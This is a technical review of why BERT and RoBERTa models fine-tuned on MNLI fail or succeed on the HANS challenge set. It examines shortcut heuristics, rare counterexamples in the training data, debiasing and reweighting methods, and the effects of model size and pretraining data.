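When overall accuracy is plotted on the probit scale, the slope from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large is about 12 times the slope from BERT-mini to BERT-base. When the implied margin is plotted instead, the ratio is only about three. Much of the bend that remained on the probit scale therefore comes from averaging accuracy near 0% on one half of HANS with accuracy near 100% on the other. This average puts the weakest models near 50%, where the probit scale stretches differences least.

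A steady climb in the implied margin explains only part of the curve. The margin hardly changes from BERT-mini to BERT-medium, then rises by 1.26 from BERT-base to BERT-large, while MNLI accuracy rises by only 0.09 on the probit scale. With the Lightning trainer, a similar jump comes earlier, from −1.75 for BERT-medium to −0.31 for BERT-base. These figures are sensitive to the assumption that every model scores 100% on the entailment half. If every model scored 98%, BERT-mini's implied margin would be −1.76, and the ratio of the two slopes would be about four.

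Scoring also affects how much repeated runs seem to differ. With the Lightning trainer, the standard deviation of HANS accuracy is 0.4 points for BERT-medium and 4 points for BERT-base. Near each model's mean, this equals about 0.09 and 0.21 units of margin, so the standard deviations differ tenfold in accuracy but little more than twofold in margin. BERT-medium's runs may have similar accuracy partly because almost none of its margins are near zero.

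HANS scoring can produce a long flat stretch at 50% followed by an accelerating rise, but the rise still requires the model's outputs to change. If accuracy on the entailment half stays near 100%, about half of the non-entailment pairs change from wrong to right between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. Scoring also doesn't explain why two BERT-base models with the same MNLI accuracy can differ by 15 points on HANS under the same scoring.

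### What continuous scores would show

The direct test is to record the margin on every HANS pair for a series of models, from the smallest BERT upwards. If progress is steady, the margins on non-entailment pairs should already be rising among the miniature BERTs, while accuracy on those pairs is still near zero. If the miniature BERTs learn nothing relevant to HANS, the margins should stay flat until around BERT-base.

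An average over all non-entailment pairs could be misleading because the 15 non-entailment templates differ greatly. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT-base got 22% on clauses after verbs such as "said" but 0% on passives. A single normal distribution describes such a mixture poorly. Some templates may cross zero while others stay far below it, so the smooth rise of the total could consist of several separate changes.

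The entailment pairs need to be measured too, since a general drift towards "non-entailment" raises every margin even if the model understands the sentences no better. Suppose that the margins average −5 on entailment pairs and −3 on non-entailment pairs, each with unit variance. The model almost always answers "entailment" and scores 50%. Yet the non-entailment pair has the higher margin in 92% of random pairings of one example from each half. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −4 would raise overall accuracy to 84%. Choosing that cut-off requires HANS labels, so this is only a diagnosis, but it distinguishes a model that cannot tell the two halves apart from one whose cut-off is in the wrong place.

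There is little published evidence of this kind. Rajič and colleagues plotted the probability that BERT-base assigns to the correct answer on HANS, but they varied γ rather than the model's size or pretraining. Because γ itself changes how certain a model is, probabilities from different γ settings are hard to compare as measures of progress.

Delaunay (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text, in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, got 66.3% of 300 HANS pairs right, but its average probability for the answer it chose was 87.6%. Its errors were concentrated among non-entailment pairs in the subsequence and constituent groups, and its confidence in those wrong answers was high. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that such a model narrowly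 misses the right answer on most of the pairs it gets wrong.

The same model's Brier score, the squared distance between its probabilities and the correct answers, was 0.511. Lower is better, and assigning 50% to both labels on every pair would have given 0.500, so the model scored slightly worse than an uninformed answer even though its accuracy was well above chance. The models with 4 to 27 billion parameters got between 89% and 94% right and were much better calibrated. However, Delaunay did not measure MNLI accuracy and tested no model between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the change happens between those sizes.

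Bhargava and colleagues weakened the evidence in MNLI training pairs by garbling the spelling of 30% of the content words. They used pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, whereas it should have changed about equally for all three labels if the models had no default answer. The threshold example assumes a default of this kind, in which the model predicts "entailment" unless the evidence against it is strong enough. But MNLI pairs have less word overlap than HANS pairs, and the experiment included no smaller models.

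### What to report besides overall accuracy

HANS results should include at least the accuracy on each half, because methods for removing shortcuts often raise accuracy on one half and lower it on the other. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* tested debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to training pairs that a simple shortcut model already gets right. *Learning from others' mistakes* used a product of experts, which combines the main model's predictions with a weak model's during training, so the main model gains less from repeating them.

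| Training of BERT-base | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | 98.4 | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| Debiased focal loss, same source | 90.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |
| Product of experts, from *Learning from others' mistakes* | 81.1 | 54.6 | 67.9 |

Debiased focal loss raises overall accuracy by 7.4 points because its accuracy rises 23 points on non-entailment examples and falls 8 points on entailment examples. It beats the product of experts on overall accuracy but does worse on non-entailment examples, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which accuracy is reported.

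Non-entailment accuracy should not be reported alone either. *UNMASK* (2026) reports it for each of the three shortcuts alongside the overall score, with the spread over three seeds. Ordinary BERT gets 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three, and 52.4% overall. The paper also tests LEACE, a method that erases selected information from a model's internal representations. LEACE does well on the non-entailment groups, but its entailment accuracy drops to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, so part of its success comes from answering "non-entailment" more often.

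Comparing HANS templates within one label can be misleading unless each template's score is read alongside that of its counterpart with the opposite label. In the data of McCoy and colleagues, BERT-base's best score on the lexical-overlap non-entailments is 39%, for conjunctions, compared with 25% for prepositional phrases. But it also rejects 23% of the conjunction pairs that are entailments, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors", while it rejects none of the entailments with prepositional phrases. Averaged over both labels, it therefore scores higher on prepositional phrases (62.5%) than on conjunctions (58%).

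The evaluation script that comes with HANS prints results at three levels of detail, so these breakdowns take no extra work. Computing margins takes more work, because the script reads a file of final answers in which neutral and contradiction are already merged. Researchers would have to save the three probabilities for each pair before merging the labels. Anyone could then apply either merge rule and compare the margins on the two halves.

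## Counterexamples in the training data

Training on MNLI barely penalizes a model for following the lexical-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set for pairs that fit each shortcut and checked how often the shortcut gives the right label.

| Shortcut | Pairs where it works | Pairs where it fails | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
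| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Because the shortcuts are nested, each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. A model that always follows the lexical-overlap shortcut gets 261 of 392,702 pairs wrong for that reason, or about one in 1,500. If the development set has the same proportion, getting all such pairs right would add less than 0.1 points of MNLI accuracy. The 19-point difference between BERT-tiny and BERT-base can therefore come entirely from other pairs.

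In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can fit these by learning that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and keep the shortcut for everything else. They are therefore weaker evidence against the shortcut than the other 128, which include pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

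Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues count 261 using what sounds like the same criterion, and neither paper explains the difference. About 618 of Tu and colleagues' pairs (85%) fall under lexical overlap but not under the two narrower shortcuts, compared with 189 (261 − 72) of McCoy and colleagues' pairs. The counts for the two narrower shortcuts together are much closer, at about 109 and 72. Most of the extra pairs therefore have the premise's words in a different order or with gaps, which a looser way of matching words would allow. For example, a rule that ignores repetition would accept a hypothesis with two occurrences of "the" when the premise has only one. On either count, complete-overlap counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

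Incomplete overlap also predicts entailment, though less reliably. *UNMASK* examined a balanced sample of MNLI, in which a third of all pairs are entailments. Among pairs where more than half the words of the shorter sentence also appear in the other, 54% are entailments. This matters for the next experiment, which removes many pairs with incomplete overlap.

### Removing counterexamples

If pretrained models do better on HANS because they learn from these few pairs, removing those pairs should remove their advantage. Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pairs, fine-tuned models on the rest of the data and measured HANS accuracy. As a control, they removed the same numbers of pairs at random.

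Removing more high-overlap pairs from the training data lowered HANS accuracy for every model. Once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change HANS accuracy, so the drop came from losing the high-overlap pairs rather than from the smaller training set. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from rare patterns in its training data but does not let it extrapolate to patterns that are absent.

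The experiment shows that these models need high-overlap non-entailment pairs, but the same paper contains evidence that such pairs aren't enough. ESIM and a randomly initialized BERT-base both score about 50% on HANS after training on the full MNLI set, which includes all the counterexamples. The miniature BERTs of Bhargava and colleagues also score about 50%, even though they are pretrained. The counterexamples are the same at both ends of the curve, so they cannot by themselves explain why one model is on the flat segment and another is on the rising one. The models differ in how much they learn from those counterexamples.

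At 6.4%, the removed pairs number about 25,000, and only 727 of them have complete overlap. Removing so many non-entailments with substantial overlap also makes overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data. HANS accuracy may fall because the models have lost examples that teach them about word order, because the overlap shortcut has become more reliable, or both. Random removal has neither effect, so it can't separate the two explanations. A better control would also remove high-overlap entailments in the same proportion, which would keep the shortcut about as reliable as before.

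### Late learning during fine-tuning

The rarity of counterexamples also helps explain why HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. Tu and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs for BERT-base, so with 727 counterexamples in the training data, one turns up about once in 17 batches. The updates in between mostly come from pairs on which the shortcut is irrelevant or correct.

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and separately tracked the non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average loss, taking more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On the development set, accuracy on such pairs levelled off around epoch ten, as HANS accuracy does, while average accuracy stopped rising around epoch five.

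The two curves flatten at the same time, and the removal experiment makes a common cause likely. Even 20 epochs of fine-tuning did not make up for removing the counterexamples from the training data. The extra epochs raised the development loss on MNLI but left accuracy almost unchanged.

MNLI accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. A researcher who stops after three epochs because MNLI accuracy has levelled off gets a model that has not yet fit most of the counterexamples.

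### How many counterexamples a pattern needs

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are to learn from. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, a similar challenge set for paraphrase detection. The training corpus for that task is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has 364,000 pairs of questions labeled for whether they mean the same thing. Questions made of the same words nearly always mean the same thing in QQP, and Tu and colleagues found only 247 exceptions. PAWS contains exceptions made by swapping words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

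Pretraining helped much less on PAWS. BERT-base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-base 42.6%, against 40.6% for BERT-base without pretraining. To find out why, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set and tested them on the rest. All models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full training set. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar. Accuracy on PAWS also fell as sentences got longer and their parse trees deeper.

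Tu and colleagues infer that QQP may have too few counterexamples for a pattern this difficult. The comparison supports that, but the HANS curve is little help in estimating how many counterexamples MNLI would need. A model trained on HANS only has to learn thirty templates, whereas one trained on MNLI has to generalize from sentences like "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency" to HANS sentences about senators and lawyers.

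If counterexamples are scarce, data from related tasks might help a model learn more from them. Tu and colleagues therefore trained on MNLI together with SNLI, QQP and PAWS, using one shared network with a separate classifier for each dataset. The last three columns give accuracy on each HANS group, averaged over both labels.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
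|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | MNLI only | 84.5 | 62.5 | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| BERT-base | Multi-task | 83.7 | 68.2 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 53.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | MNLI only | 87.4 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Multi-task | 86.4 | 72.8 | 90.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 |

BERT-base gains almost six points on HANS and loses 0.8 on MNLI. Nearly all of the gain is on the lexical overlap heuristic, for which MNLI has the most counterexamples. RoBERTa-base does not gain overall. Leaving out QQP lowers BERT-base's HANS score by 5.0 points, compared with 3.6 for PAWS and 1.3 for SNLI, so the ordinary paraphrase data in QQP matter at least as much as the PAWS challenge set.

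The ranking of the three HANS groups by accuracy also fits the counterexample account. Subtracting the nested counts of McCoy and colleagues gives 189 counterexamples for lexical overlap alone, 58 for the constituent shortcut and 14 for subsequences that are not constituents. Both models trained only on MNLI do best on lexical overlap and worst on subsequences. But the groups also differ in difficulty, and several subsequence templates use sentences that people misread.

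Tu and colleagues also ran a removal experiment on paraphrases. With QQP as the main task and the NLI corpora (including HANS) as additional data, BERT-base scored 45.9% on PAWS, up from 36.1%. Accuracy dropped to 38.2% when they removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI instead made hardly more difference than removing random MNLI pairs. The additional data therefore work mainly by helping the model generalize from counterexamples in the main task.

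This is cleaner evidence than the experiment on HANS, because removing 228 of the 364,000 pairs undoes most of the gain while barely changing how well word overlap predicts the label across the corpus. However, it concerns a different task, and even the best score here is below 50%.

### Adding counterexamples

Adding counterexamples to the training data is another way to test the account. McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs generated from the HANS templates, none of which occur in HANS. They repeated this five times, leaving out six of the thirty templates each time, and tested the models on the missing ones. The accuracies below are their results averaged over the templates.

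| Model | MNLI | HANS, all templates in training | Withheld templates, entailment | Withheld templates, non-entailment | Withheld templates, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 66.0 | 81 | 60 | 21 | 41 |
| ESIM | 77.6 | 100 | 71 | 35 | 53 |
| SPINN | 63.9 | 97 | 64 | 34 | 49 |
| BERT-base | 84.4 | 100 | 73 | 56 | 64 |

With all templates in training, ESIM's accuracy on HANS rises from 50% to 100%, while its MNLI accuracy changes by 0.3 points. A model that scores 77% on MNLI can therefore do well on HANS, and the flat segment depends on the training set as well as on the models. DA is the exception because it doesn't use word order, so no number of examples would help it distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor".

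On the withheld templates, the three models without pretraining fall back to around 50% or below, which suggests that they mostly learned the templates they were trained on. BERT keeps some of its gain and scores 64%.

BERT's scores vary widely around that average, and some of the high ones are misleading. It gets 100% on the withheld pairs in which "unless" or "if" introduces the clause, but only 3% on the matching pairs with "because", where the clause is entailed, so it has evidently learned to reject both. Its score on entailed passives is 0%, probably because the training set still contained passives that were not entailments. Its success on sentences with adverbs is more convincing, since it gets 84% right after words like "probably" and 96% right after words like "certainly" without having seen either template.

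McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons such as "X is not more nasty than Y" with X and Y swapped, a kind of sentence that HANS lacks. After training on the HANS-like pairs, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS sentences are short, so part of what BERT learned may be tied to length.

Template-built examples resemble the test too closely to show whether BERT could have learned the same thing from ordinary sentences. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) instead made counterexamples from MNLI sentences in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They considered two explanations for BERT's failures. Pretraining may not give BERT the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, or BERT may have that knowledge but see too few examples in MNLI that train it to use it.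 If the second explanation is right, training on a few counterexamples of one construction should also improve accuracy on others.

Their most effective method used a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as a new premise. They swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each number. The column for no added pairs comes from 100 runs.

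| HANS examples | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment: subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-entailment: relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Non-entailment: passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Non-entailment: all lexical overlap | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Non-entailment: subsequence | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Non-entailment: constituent | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
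| HANS overall | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

MNLI accuracy was 84% throughout. BERT also improved on relative clauses, which the added pairs were not designed to teach. This supports the view that it already had much of the necessary knowledge. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels didn't help, so BERT needs more than a signal that word order can be unreliable. Accuracy on passives stayed very low, and Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a good enough representation of them.

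Overall accuracy rose much less than accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on lexical-overlap entailments and from 99% to 85% on subsequence entailments. BERT became more likely to answer "non-entailment" in general, and also better at distinguishing non-entailment from entailment.

The added sets are about as small as MNLI's existing set of counterexamples. Adding 405 pairs did far more than the 261 or 727 natural ones had done in three epochs of training, so the number of counterexamples can't be all that matters. Unlike the natural ones, the new pairs all illustrate the same point and contain no negation that could account for their labels. Some of those labels are even wrong, since a buyer who met a seller was presumably also met by the seller.

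### Selecting and reweighting training pairs

Adding examples requires knowing which ones are missing. A researcher could instead try to make better use of the counterexamples already in MNLI by training on a better selection of pairs. Bhargava and colleagues recorded the probability a model assigned to each training pair's correct label over several epochs. They called a pair "hard" if this probability stayed low and "ambiguous" if it fluctuated. They trained new models on the easiest 25% of the data for two epochs, then on growing numbers of hard or ambiguous pairs.

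RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS when trained on hard pairs amounting to about 25% of the training data. Adding another 13% of the data wiped out the gain on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues found no such amount for BERT-base. With ambiguous pairs, RoBERTa-large did well on HANS early on but lost this ability before it reached 60% on MNLI. Choosing a varied sample, by grouping the pairs into 512 clusters and drawing from all of them, didn't help BERT-base either. A good selection is so easy to miss that finding it requires checking HANS accuracy along the way, which means HANS is no longer an independent test.

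Reweighting keeps all the pairs but reduces the influence of those that the shortcut already solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first trained a weak model that sees only how the words of premise and hypothesis overlap. They also trained an ordinary BERT-base as a teacher. If β is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, and p̂ⱼ the teacher's probability for label j, the final model learns to reproduce

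$$s_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

The teacher's probabilities are unchanged when β is 0 and become nearly equal across the three labels when β is close to 1. For example, if the teacher gives 90% to entailment and 5% to each of the other labels, and the weak model is 80% sure of entailment, which is correct, so β is 0.8, the target for entailment drops to about 47%. The final model still learns that entailment is the best answer, but it is not trained to treat word overlap as a reason for confidence.

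| BERT-base, five runs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Teacher's probabilities without rescaling | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighted pairs without a teacher's full probabilities | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

In the same experiments, a product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Utama and colleagues traced most of that loss to the pairs that the weak model could solve, because the main model had learned too little from them.

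Learning from the teacher's unscaled probabilities adds 3.3 points on HANS, although this step uses no information about word overlap, so some of the improvement is a general benefit of softer labels. The full method adds about 14 points on the subsequence group and 9 on the constituent group, but only one on lexical overlap, which is a different pattern from that of multi-task training.

All of this requires knowing the shortcut in advance. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the search for shortcuts. A language model reads MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, written as short programs. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in held-out data. It then rewrites pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Ten patterns passed the statistical test, including three versions of word overlap.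 Nine of the ten affected BERT-base, and six affected RoBERTa-base.

A product of experts built on the discovered patterns raises BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a variant that also balances the groups of pairs reaches 65.0%. These are means of three runs, with standard deviations of over four points. On non-entailments, the product of experts raises accuracy from 10% to 54% for lexical overlap, but only from 1% to 15% for subsequences.

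Gains like these depend heavily on the baseline. With five epochs and 1,024 pairs per update, BERT-base gets at most about 1,900 updates in *UNMASK*, whereas Tu and colleagues made about 12,000 in each of 20 epochs. Their ordinary BERT-base scored 62.5%, almost as much as the product of experts in *UNMASK*. Utama and colleagues reported 69.1%, which Bhargava and colleagues matched with ordinary fine-tuning using their Lightning trainer. A longer or different fine-tuning run might have produced some of these gains without the added methods.

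The RoBERTa-base results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The model's ordinary score in *UNMASK* is 74.5%, about the same as the 74.1% that Tu and colleagues got with much longer training. The product of experts still raises the *UNMASK* score to 78.0%, but even then the model gets only 36% of the subsequence non-entailments right.

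## Model size and pretraining data

BERT-mini and RoBERTa-large learn very different amounts from the same counterexamples in MNLI. They differ in both size and the amount of pretraining text, and "more pretraining" can refer to either difference.

Tu and colleagues tested four pretrained models that come close to separating the effects of model size and pretraining data. The two RoBERTa models have the same architectures as BERT-base and BERT-large but were pretrained on about 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB. HANS accuracy rises by 8.9 points from BERT-base to BERT-large, but by only 3.0 from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large. Moving from BERT to RoBERTa adds 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size. A larger model and more text both seem to help, and each helps less when the other is already high. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of more text, because RoBERTa's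 developers also trained for longer and dropped the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. Both of the larger gains are also measured from BERT-base, whose HANS score depends heavily on the fine-tuning setup.

### The HEUR score

Bandel and colleagues varied model size and the length of fine-tuning together, using only the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They measure reliance on the shortcut with a heuristic score:

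$$\text{HEUR} = \text{accuracy where the shortcut works} - \text{accuracy where it fails}$$

A model that always follows the shortcut has a HEUR of 100, and lower scores are better. Each model was fine-tuned six times with different seeds and learning rates. The arrows in the table lead from the median after one epoch to the median after six, and the last column is the mean of the two HANS accuracies.

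| Model | MNLI | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | HEUR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 64.0 → 68.6 | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 | 50.1 → 50.2 |
| BERT-mini | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 49.5 → 49.5 |
| BERT-medium | 79.0 → 81.0 | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 71.2 → 37.1 | 49.0 → 52.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
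| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

After one epoch, HEUR is 93.7 for BERT-base and 63.5 for BERT-large, and 89.7 for RoBERTa-base and 18.4 for RoBERTa-large. MNLI accuracy is only 1.1 points higher for the large BERT model and 1.9 points higher for the large RoBERTa model. Five more epochs lower HEUR for every model. Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer fine-tuning both reduce reliance on word overlap. They consider the effect substantial, but interpret Tu and colleagues' results as showing a marginal one.

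HEUR makes some of these improvements look bigger than they are. Let *e* be the share of entailment pairs that a model labels "entailment", and *n* the share of non-entailment pairs that it labels "entailment". The two accuracies are *e* and 1 − *n*, so

$$\text{HEUR} = e - (1 - n) = 2 \cdot \frac{e + n}{2} - 1$$

The two halves of HANS are equal in size, so (*e* + *n*)/2 is how often the model answers "entailment". HEUR depends only on that frequency, not on whether the answers are right, so a perfect model and a coin toss both score 0.

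Between one epoch and six, BERT-base's HEUR falls by 75 points, but its mean accuracy rises by only about two. It has mostly learned to answer "entailment" less often, on both entailment and non-entailment examples. RoBERTa-base's HEUR falls by a similar amount, 68.5 points, but the model gets better at telling the two classes apart. Its accuracy on non-entailments rises from 10% to 77%, and it still gets 98% of the entailments right.

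Mean accuracy still shows the flat segment. No BERT model up to base size gets above 53% on this part of HANS, even after six epochs and with 84.5% on MNLI, while BERT-large reaches 75%. But Tu and colleagues got 75.8% from BERT-base on the same part of HANS after training for up to 20 epochs, so six epochs may be too few for BERT-base.

The table also allows a rough comparison of sizes, because RoBERTa-base after six epochs and RoBERTa-large after one have similar MNLI accuracy (87.1% and 87.8%). Their mean HANS accuracies are 87.4% and 90.6%. Much of the larger model's advantage here is that it reaches roughly the same accuracy in one pass over the data as the smaller model does in six.

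Results on other tasks are less uniform. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on question paraphrases and tested it on PAWS, the challenge set of paraphrases with swapped words. After six epochs, HEUR was 68.2 for the base model and 70.9 for the large one, so size didn't help. They also built ALSQA, a reading test of 365 questions that annotators had reworded to share more words with the passage. The shortcut is to assume that the passage answers any question that repeats its words. After one epoch, ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to detect replaced words, had a HEUR of 58.1 in its small version, 37.1 in its base version and 18.1 in its large version. Five more epochs changed these scores by at most 1.2 points. Size did help on this task, although ordinary development accuracy also rose with size, from 72% to 90%.

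### Perplexity on improbable sentences

A larger model might do better on HANS because it has more capacity to adjust during fine-tuning, or because pretraining already made it better at handling rare cases. Bandel and colleagues looked for evidence of the second explanation in models that had not yet been fine-tuned. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than the models and ranked them by the average probability assigned by three sizes of GPT-2, a text-generating model. They then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on the most probable fifth and the least probable fifth. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, with 1 being perfect prediction.

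| Step | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny to mini | 13.9 → 5.6 (−60%) | 75.6 → 31.7 (−58%) |
| BERT-mini to medium | 5.6 → 3.2 (−43%) | 31.7 → 16.0 (−50%) |
| BERT-medium to base | 3.2 → 2.5 (−22%) | 16.0 → 11.2 (−30%) |
| BERT-base to large | 2.5 → 2.4 (−4%) | 11.2 → 9.5 (−15%) |
| RoBERTa-base to large | 2.4 → 2.2 (−8%) | 14.1 → 9.4 (−33%) |

Most of the improvement from base to large models is on improbable sentences. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models can store more rare patterns during pretraining, and that this ability later helps them learn from counterexamples.

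The evidence for this is fairly weak. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a model with a perplexity of 2.5 has little room to improve. On the logarithmic scale that pretraining optimizes, the step from base to large reduces the loss by about 4% on probable and 7% on improbable sentences for BERT, and by 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The gap is much smaller on this scale, and there is none from tiny to mini. A counterexample in MNLI also need not contain an improbable sentence. Its combination of overlap and label is rare, which the perplexity test can't measure because it has no labels.

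### Models with equal MNLI accuracy

A larger model usually does better on MNLI too, so its higher HANS score could just reflect its higher MNLI accuracy. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models at the same in-distribution accuracy. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI subsets of different sizes to get a range of MNLI accuracies, then interpolated between the results. They counted one model as more robust than another if it had higher out-of-distribution accuracy at the same MNLI accuracy.

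The experiments varied model size and pretraining data separately. The size experiments used five BERT models, from tiny to large. The data experiments used RoBERTa-base pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, which keeps the architecture fixed, unlike a comparison of BERT with RoBERTa. Models were fine-tuned for ten epochs, and the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy was kept.

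Liu and colleagues found that more pretraining text raised out-of-distribution accuracy at equal MNLI accuracy, while larger model size made hardly any difference. These results are averages over HANS, SNLI and the medical corpus MedNLI, so they are not evidence about HANS in particular. Liu and colleagues stress that results on individual test sets can differ from the average, and they found a case in sentiment analysis where larger models were less robust.

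Liu and colleagues published their HANS results as plots, without a table of scores. For models trained on MNLI, the accuracy axis extends to about 70% in the BERT plot and 65% in the RoBERTa plot. For models trained on SNLI, it extends to about 62% and 58%. If the axes fit the data closely, some RoBERTa-base models pretrained on a billion tokens or fewer already score well above chance, but the axis ranges don't show which model does best at a given MNLI accuracy.

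### Linguistic and surface features

Experiments by Min and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes much of the grammar HANS requires but still bases its answers on word overlap. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested how the amount of pretraining text affects which of these features a model relies on. The researchers pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words. All the models pretrained on at least 10 million words are the same size as RoBERTa-base, so comparing them isolates the effect of the amount of text better than most comparisons do.

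They fine-tuned these models on 20 artificial tasks, each with two possible rules. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 has neither. A model can learn the linguistic rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the", since both fit the training data. The test sentences have one feature without the other, so the model's answers show which rule it learned. The score is the correlation between those answers and the linguistic rule, from −1 if the model always follows the surface rule to 1 if it always follows the linguistic rule.

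Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one available. Most could, even with little pretraining, though models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. When a surface feature and a linguistic feature were both available, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words clearly favoured the surface feature overall. Only RoBERTa-base regularly leaned towards the linguistic feature, but it still often relied on the surface one.

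They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples that fit only the linguistic rule.

| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | around 0% |

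More pretraining data could produce a flat and then a rising segment without any change in the fine-tuning data. In Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, with counterexamples fixed at 0.3%, models still mostly follow the surface rule when pretraining text increases from 1 million to 100 million words, but an increase to 1 billion reverses that preference. Complete-overlap counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of MNLI, which is about the rate at which the amount of pretraining text matters most in these tasks. The resemblance is only suggestive, because most MNLI pairs don't have complete overlap and so have no bearing on the choice between rules. Warstadt and colleagues also expect NLI to need more pretraining than their tasks, since it combines grammar with meaning and knowledge of the world.

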